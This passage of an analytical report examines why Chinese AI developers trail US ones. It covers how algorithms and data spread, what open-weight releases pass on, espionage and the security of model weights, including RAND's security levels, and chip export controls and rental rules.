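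Scale also affects who can make discoveries. A method that helps a large model a lot may look unimpressive in a small one, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Finding out which methods work at scale takes expensive experiments, which favours the leader. But a follower that learns which idea worked avoids most of the failures, so how much followers benefit depends on how quickly that knowledge reaches them.

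### How methods reach followers

Most of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction come from two changes that anyone could read about in papers. Google researchers described the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022. Chinese developers could use both without hiring anyone or copying a model's outputs.

Leading companies have since become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues noted that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They expected methods to spread mainly through employees who change companies, but also through leaks and independent discovery. Staff moves probably help US rivals more than Chinese ones, since most of the Chinese-origin researchers Qian followed stayed at US institutions.

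Independent discovery can still be fast. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 preview, although OpenAI had not explained how to train such a model. DeepSeek may have started before the preview, so rediscovery may have taken longer than four months. DeepSeek then published its method, which made OpenAI's secret much less valuable to everyone else.

Data may spread less easily than algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers now train models on text that they have carefully filtered, or generated with other models, to teach the skills that benchmarks test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and public datasets of 2019 with newer ones and also found that data contributed more than model design.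 However, they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

Some of that data is public. Collections of web text that anyone can use are now much larger and better filtered than the one OpenAI used for GPT-2. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, and they don't publish what they buy. A follower has to pay to create its own, buy from the same suppliers or extract something similar from the leader's models. If data is the main source of efficiency gains, a follower can't get the leader's 6x or 10x a year just by reading papers.

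The catch-up formula can include secrecy. If new methods reach the follower d years late, the wait becomes

T = 12 × (ln R + d ln r) / (ln r + ln h)

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computation, its computation grows 4.1x a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year, it needs about nine months to match the leader's current capability. A six-month delay in getting the leader's methods raises that to 12 months. Each month of secrecy adds a little over half a month to the lag, because part of the follower's progress comes from growth in computation. A 12-month wait would be longer than any since GPT-4, so either the important methods have reached Chinese developers within a few months, or distillation and other borrowing have made up for the delay.

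The inputs are too uncertain to tell which explanation is right. Still, leading US companies had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023, and the lag did not visibly grow over the next three years. It should have visibly grown by now if secrecy about methods were enough to hold followers back.

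## What open-weight releases pass on to followers

Other developers can learn how a model works from a paper, but an open-weight release gives them the model itself. Some researchers say China's embrace of open weights is closing its capability gap with the US, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This could mean open weights help a developer near the frontier catch up with the leader, or that they give everyone else a model about as good as the previous generation's best. The evidence is much stronger for the second effect.

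### What a downloader gets

Once a developer releases a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further. They can also remove its safety behaviour, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) points out. The developer can't take the weights back. Developers usually publish a technical report too, and some use permissive licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, which allows free commercial use, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*.

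A downloader rarely gets the training data or the full training code. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted in its September 2026 report came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. When Z.ai launched GLM-5 in February, it didn't disclose its training data, method or architectural details, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Z.ai does publish some of its tools, such as its reinforcement learning software, slime. A downloader can therefore improve a model but not rebuild it, and has to wait for the original developer to make a better base.

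Downloading an open-weight model saves a follower less computation than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $10 million at the prices DeepSeek assumed for V3. The experiments Moonshot ran to learn how to train the model probably cost far more, and the follower benefits from those too.

Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, almost 50 times the memory of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more AI chips for serving K3, according to Tom's Hardware. Most users pay a hosting company instead, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. But a developer that wants to train K3 further needs a large cluster, so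 the biggest open models are most useful to companies that already have money and chips.

### Who has built on whom

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) dates the start of serious competition from open weights to February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its January 2024 report on its first large language model that the design largely followed Llama's. DeepSeek used Meta's published design but trained its own weights.

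Chinese models have since replaced American ones as the most common base for new models in South Korea. In 2023, 79.5% of the new models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were built on a US model, and 1.2% were built on a Chinese one. In the first eight months of 2026, the US share was 35.9% and the Chinese share was 49.3%. The figures come from Rockbridge Network Korea, a Korean think tank, as reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' article *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*.

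Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 864 of the 1,845 models from 2026, compared with about 45 for all other Chinese models together. Qwen comes in many small sizes, so developers probably chose it because they could afford to run and adapt it. The count shows how popular Qwen is, but it doesn't show that any of its users came close to the frontier.

Larger companies have also switched. In March 2026, Cursor, a US maker of programming tools, launched Composer 2 as its own model without naming the model it was built on. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026) reports that within 24 hours a developer found a model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the API logs, which suggested that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5 with further reinforcement learning. *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), also treats Composer 2 as built on Kimi.

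王 reports that Thomson Reuters and the legal AI company Harvey have also moved from closed US models to Chinese open ones, partly because they fear losing access. In June, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days, but no outside party can switch off a model that runs on a customer's own servers.

The leading Chinese developers mostly borrow one another's designs rather than their weights. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes the model's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Z.ai built DeepSeek's sparse attention, a cheaper way of processing long texts, into GLM-5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use the same kind of built-in memory to recall what they have learned, according to Help Net Security. But these companies use their own models as the base for further training. Moonshot made Kimi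 K3.1 Pro from K3, and Z.ai made GLM-5.4, its November flagship, by running 28 layers of GLM-5 twice, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026).

### The effect on the lag at the frontier

A developer 18 months behind the frontier can cut its lag by a year by downloading an open-weight model that is only six months behind. The download doesn't help the company that published the model, or anyone already level with it. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their weights can bring weaker developers up to the level of Moonshot or Z.ai, but they don't bring Moonshot or Z.ai closer to Anthropic. Because a country's lag depends on its best developer, these releases don't reduce China's.

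American weights could do that only if they were better than what Chinese developers already had. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B probably was in the summer of 2024, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably wasn't in August 2025. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 on the ECI, with a wide margin of error. This is 5 points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had published 11 days earlier, and 9 points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

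Shared designs are a more plausible way for openness to speed up China's best developers. If DeepSeek finds a form of attention that needs less compute, Moonshot and Z.ai can adopt it without repeating the research and use their chips for something else. In the model of the gap used earlier, this raises f, the progress followers make without copying the leader. US companies can use the same papers, and nobody has measured who benefits more. Developers could also publish their methods without releasing their weights, so this effect depends more on open research than on open weights.

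Releasing open weights might even leave companies further behind, because it reduces revenue that could pay for chips. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, found that open models' share of the tokens companies use rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. If both shares cover the same customers, a token from a closed model went from costing about twice as much as one from an open model to between five and six times as much. But Zhang Youyu, a researcher at Peking University, told 李 that openness is an efficient way to win customers for now, and closed Chinese models might have sold even less abroad.

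Keeping weights private hasn't given Alibaba a visible advantage. Its API-only Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on the ECI, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later, scored 151.6. The difference is within the margin of error, and the companies differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that releasing weights does a developer little harm.

### How far last season's capability spreads

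Open weights spread older capabilities. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, received about 48% of developers' requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, from 5 to 11 October 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

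Some large companies have made the same choice. The British bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Revolut runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers. One investor predicted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. But closed models still take 96% of spending in Menlo's figures, so many customers evidently find the newest capabilities worth the price.

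Private users get even older capabilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. According to a copy of the underlying analysis on Longterm Wiki, one RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI based this on four benchmarks and warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests. The largest open models have since become too big for consumer hardware. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, so home users now run much smaller models than these.

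Most of the shortfall in Mozilla's September figures comes from hardware limits. The best open model of any size was only 3 points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best that runs on one server was 10 points behind and the best that runs on one graphics chip was 23 points behind. Someone with one chip therefore loses about 20 of those 23 points because the model has to be small.

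Open-weight models that can run on a phone are further behind. In *Gemma 4 vs GPT 4o*, Tunguz says that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. But the comparison uses a single coding test, so the lag for general use may well be longer.

### Delayed weights and new releases

Chinese developers have begun to attach more conditions to their best models.

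| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Published | MIT License |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Promised for two weeks later, since published | Security review for hosts with over $10 billion in revenue |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Published on 4 November | Separate agreement for hosts with over $20 million in annual revenue |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Promised after safety work, with no date | Not announced |

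Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released version solves 81% of the problems on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. So a developer may now deliberately release an open model that is weaker than the best one it could have published.

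Money is probably another reason. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* suggests that safety is the official argument for holding back GLM-5.4, and that Z.ai now wants users to pay. Goldman Sachs had suggested in July that Chinese developers could charge cloud companies to host their open models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Moonshot's agreement for large hosts lets it do so. Alibaba has offered several flagship models only through an API, and Meta, once the main source of open weights, has done the same with Muse Spark.

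Smaller models are becoming easier to get, though. Z.ai published the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT License without a delay. In the US, Google has released Gemma 4 and Thinking Machines Inkling-Small, which fits on one Nvidia B300 data-centre chip. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting US companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule.

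A two-week delay barely affects the gap, since the frontier rises by only about half an ECI point in that time. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models, users and weaker developers would fall further behind, but China's own lag would barely change at first. The open-weight lag would then no longer be a useful proxy for China's lag. Over time, Chinese developers might earn more from closed models, but they would learn less from one another if they also kept their methods secret.

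The effect of US companies releasing more model weights would depend on how old the models were. US companies don't publish the weights of even their older models, partly for fear of distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute. Anyone who holds a model's weights can generate unlimited answers and see all of its reasoning, and the developer can't stop them by banning an account. But Chinese developers have usually matched a leading US model well within a year. Moonshot would therefore learn little from a US model published a year after launch, while developers in South Korea and elsewhere would gain an alternative to Qwen. Publishing the model after three months could spare Chinese developers much of the time they would otherwise need to match it.

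## What espionage has taken and what it could take

US companies don't publish the weights of their best models, so a follower that wants them has to steal them. A thief could also take the training methods and code behind a model, or the designs of the chips and data centres that run it.

Stolen weights would save the most work at once, because they are the product of everything the leader spent on computing power, data and research. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists only two other things a thief would need to use them: enough computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. But the thief gets one finished model, which soon becomes outdated.

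A stolen training method stays useful for longer than a stolen model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards. The thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit. A stolen method also loses its value once other developers discover it or find a better one, which may take weeks or years.

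Methods are also easier to carry away than model weights. Copying a file as large as Kimi K3's weights (about 1.56 terabytes) at one megabyte a second would take 18 days, whereas an employee can remember a good idea or mention it at a party.

Stolen hardware designs save a follower engineering time, but they don't improve its AI until it has built the hardware. Stolen software that makes thousands of chips work together is probably more useful, because a follower can adapt it to chips it already owns.

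### The Google engineer

In the best-known criminal case over AI secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that turns thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In 2023 Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. A company document he circulated that November contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported.

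In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The Zhisuan document and Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme date from later in 2023.

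The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and said the standard range of zero to six months was too low. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

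The case shows that one employee could copy valuable secrets from Google for almost a year, but it is much weaker evidence that theft has helped China catch up. Neither Zhisuan nor Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, develops any of China's leading models. The trade secrets also concerned infrastructure, not a trained model or the method for training one.

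Outside hackers have taken secrets from large technology companies too. RAND cites Operation Aurora, a cyberattack that compromised trade secrets at Google and other US companies, and the theft of Microsoft source code by the hacking group Lapsus$. These attacks show that even companies that spend heavily on security can lose code, though neither was aimed at language models.

### Why there are no famous thefts of weights

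As of early December 2026, there is no well-known case of a foreign government stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which somebody leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites Meta's Llama, leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024. A public leak helps every developer that can download the model, but a government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself.

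The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Skilled state hackers often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may also prefer not to announce it.

If you thought there was a 20% chance that a government had stolen a frontier model, and a 10% chance that such a theft would be public by now, hearing of no theft should lower your estimate only to 18%. If the chance of the theft being public were 80%, your estimate should fall to 5%.

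If a Chinese developer had stolen a leading US model and released it under its own name, China's lag on benchmarks would suddenly have dropped to almost nothing. But on the ECI, Chinese developers have taken four to nine months to pass each leading US model since GPT-4. It is therefore unlikely that anyone has released a stolen frontier model, though someone could still be using one in secret.

### How hard the weights are to steal

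RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a company's model weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
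| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in use, eight layers |

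In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most.

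Companies say little about which level they have reached. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is closer to SL3 than to SL4. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, a practice that would fall short even of SL2.

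Protecting methods is harder because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate set of five security levels for methods, based on giving each employee only the information they need. At the top two levels, a company may have to work in isolated facilities, vet its staff as a government would, and restrict researchers' travel and communication.

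Such restrictions could slow the leader's own research. In the simple model of spillover used earlier, the gap settled at 9 points. If tighter security cut spillover by a tenth but also slowed the leader from 15 to 14 points a year, the gap would settle at 8.9 points, so the leader would have gained nothing. Protecting weights on a few servers should slow research less, since most researchers don't need to copy them.

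### The lag after a theft

Suppose a Chinese developer steals the best US model on the day it is finished. The developer's lag falls to nearly zero. If the developer can only run the model, the lag then grows by a month every month, because the stolen model stays the same while US models improve. The developer's own models, which were about seven months behind, reach the stolen model's level about seven months later. After that, the lag is the same as if the theft had never happened.

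The benefit lasts longer if the developer can train successors from the stolen weights. The gap then starts at zero and grows back according to

G(t) = ((g − f)/s) × (1 − e^(−st))

Here t is the number of years since the theft, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the earlier model. The table again uses g = 15, f = 6 and s = 1, which gives a lag of 7.2 months without a theft.

| Time since the theft | Lag if the thief can only run the model | Lag if the thief can build on it |
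|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 months | 0 months |
| 3 months | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| 24 months | 7.2 | 6.2 |

Even in the better case for the thief, more than half of its old lag returns within a year. A thief that could take every new US model would stay close behind indefinitely, so keeping intruders out matters more to the leader than any single loss.

Assuming that the lag starts at zero is optimistic for the thief. If the stolen model is already three months old and the leader is using a better one internally, the lag starts at three months. The thief also needs chips. A research team could run a very large model on a modest cluster, but serving millions of customers would take far more hardware and risk revealing the theft. The lag on public benchmarks might therefore not change.

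However, the table leaves out some uses of a stolen model. The thief could distil it as freely as an open-weight model, and could also use it for AI research.

Stolen methods would shorten the lag by less at first, but the effect would last longer. In the earlier example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power, a six-month delay in getting new methods added about three months to the wait. A spy who passed on every new method immediately could save the follower those three months for as long as the spying continued. Lawful movement of staff and ideas may already have provided much of that saving.

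Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the theft of methods could "compress years of AI progress for adversaries". That may be true for a country far behind the frontier, but China's best developers are less than a year behind, so stolen methods couldn't save them years in catching up.

They don't estimate what a particular theft would be worth, but cite a security forecast from AI 2027 as an attempt to do so. AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, Chinese spies steal the leading US company's best model in February 2027, and China's main developer uses it to speed up its own research. The US company has more computing power and soon builds better models, so China remains slightly behind. This resembles the right-hand column of the table, but the scenario assumes the theft and its effects, so it isn't evidence that either will happen.

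### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the obvious historical comparison, because Soviet agents worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. The US was the only country with the bomb from July 1945 to August 1949 (Michael Gordin, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union "months or even years", according to a 1995 profile published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted up to six years instead of four.

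The Soviet Union could use the secrets because it already had good physicists. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says the Soviets could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though probably more slowly. Having the secrets was also not enough by itself. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trick.

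A lack of materials and industrial capacity held the Soviet bomb project back more than a lack of physics knowledge did. According to Gordin, the US controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and the shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project. Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany at the end of the war. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, estimated that this saved a year in building the first reactor, which is within the range of estimates for the time saved by all of the espionage. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining or searching for uranium. A country that steals AI training methods likewise needs chips and data centres to use them.

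The comparison understates what stolen weights could do. Soviet spies took information about how to build a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build it. Weights are a finished model that a thief can copy at almost no cost and run on existing chips.

In other ways, the comparison overstates the value of espionage in AI. A working bomb was a fixed goal, so the Soviet Union kept any time it saved in reaching it, whereas a stolen model falls further behind with every new US release. The Soviet Union also had no bomb in 1945, while Chinese developers already have models that trail the frontier by months, so espionage can't save them two years.

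## Whether scarce computing power holds followers back

A follower needs chips to use anything it takes from the leader, legally or not. It needs them first for experiments, then for the final training run, and then for serving customers. These uses compete, because a chip being used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time.

A large Chinese developer can probably manage the final training run, the part that gets the most attention. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as the better-known H100. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). On paper, the centre could repeat V3's final run in about a day and a half.

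It is harder to save computing power on experiments, since most ideas fail and nobody knows in advance which ones will. Qian writes that a shortage of computing power leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to attract people from the US. She also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic use their chips. Pre-training fell from 67% of the total in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from about 5% to 55%. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power because the model has to generate huge numbers of trial answers. A company with enough chips for one large pre-training run may therefore still have too few for post-training, which now takes up most of its rivals' computing power.

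Revenue from customers helps AI companies pay for their next chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Computing power in each country

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, largely from customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Its earlier estimate, for May 2025, put the US share at about three quarters and China's at 15%, but it covered only large clusters of chips, so the two estimates don't show that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

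Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had just under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide. An H100-equivalent is the computing power one H100 has on paper. China's total could be from 1.5 to 2.8 million, depending on how many chips smugglers brought in. Stanford HAI gives a lower world total of 17.1 million.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and these account for 23% of China's computing power in 2026, according to an outside estimate that the bank Natixis cites in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). If the rented chips are in addition to the 10% of the world's computing power located in China, Chinese companies use about 13% of the world total, and the US advantage is between five and six to one instead of seven to one. On the American side, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't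 use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's capacity isn't available to the leading laboratories.

The largest sites differ more than the national totals. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

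Estimates for individual training runs are older and less certain. Training Grok 3, one of the largest American runs with a public estimate, took roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. That is more than 50 times the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model on the ECI when Moonshot released it in January 2026. At 40% of their rated speed, a common assumption for training, Horinger's chips would need about four months for a run as large as Grok 3's. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet outscored Grok 3 with a tenth of the computation, so a larger run does not guarantee a better model. Kimi K3 and the US models of 2026 probably took more computation than these examples.

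### How chips reached China despite the controls

The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November 2023. Between the two rules, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, which it had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, and DeepSeek later used H800s to train V3.

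Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the second set of limits. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the US required licences for the chip in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China more advanced chips for a 25% fee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

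*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, warned that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and would more than double its stock. But permission to export doesn't mean that chips arrive, and in April 2026 Epoch AI was still unsure how much the looser export rules had changed legal shipments.

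Smuggled chips probably supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as xAI had at the time, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from cases in indictments and news reports, discounts some of the allegations, and assumes that outsiders notice only about a quarter of the smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each one probably handles.

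The case-based calculation depends heavily on two companies, whose cases make up almost 90% of the computing power in the alleged diversions. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

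Renting computing power was easier. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, since the customer received no hardware. Chinese companies could therefore use data centres in Malaysia or Singapore with chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

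### The rental rules of November 2026

A BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 H100s, on which DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have taken five months. Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, with an exception for US companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception.

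The rule leaves some gaps. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent a few hundred chips in each of many separate places. That would be a poor way to train a very large model but good enough for many experiments and for serving customers. Chinese companies can also still lease data centres in the US, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule won't take full effect before mid-February 2027.

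The market reacted sooner, and within days data centres in Asia were trying to sell spare capacity to US buyers, Bloomberg reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Its source was Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. By his company's index, the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That is weak evidence of a glut, because the price had already been falling in October and was still over 50% higher than a year earlier. Jain would also profit from matching these sellers with buyers. If he is right, though, American developers will get some of the chips that their Chinese rivals lose.

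Reuters reported in late November that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release that month (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One of Reuters' two sources blamed the delay partly on US defences against distillation and said that the new US chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware cited Reuters as saying that Z.ai was late because it had less access to chips, but in Reuters' account the chip rule, which had been in force for only about a week, threatens a further delay and did not cause the existing one.

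Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that the usual gap between its major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all overseas capacity, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, although the new rule applies there too, and it plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

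### Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia's Rubin

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table compares its newest chip with Nvidia's B300 and with Rubin, the generation Nvidia began shipping in the second half of 2026. The figures come from Epoch AI (2026) and Tom's Hardware.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrillion operations per second (4-bit) | 2 | 13.5 | 35 to 50 |
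| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 | 19 to 22 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 | not given |
| Chips linked in one fast network | up to 8,192 | 72 | 72 |

At 8-bit precision, the Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. It compares better in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Generating text depends heavily on bandwidth. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the Ascend offers as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. Huawei also links far more chips together, though data crossing such a large network may have to pass through several congested connections.

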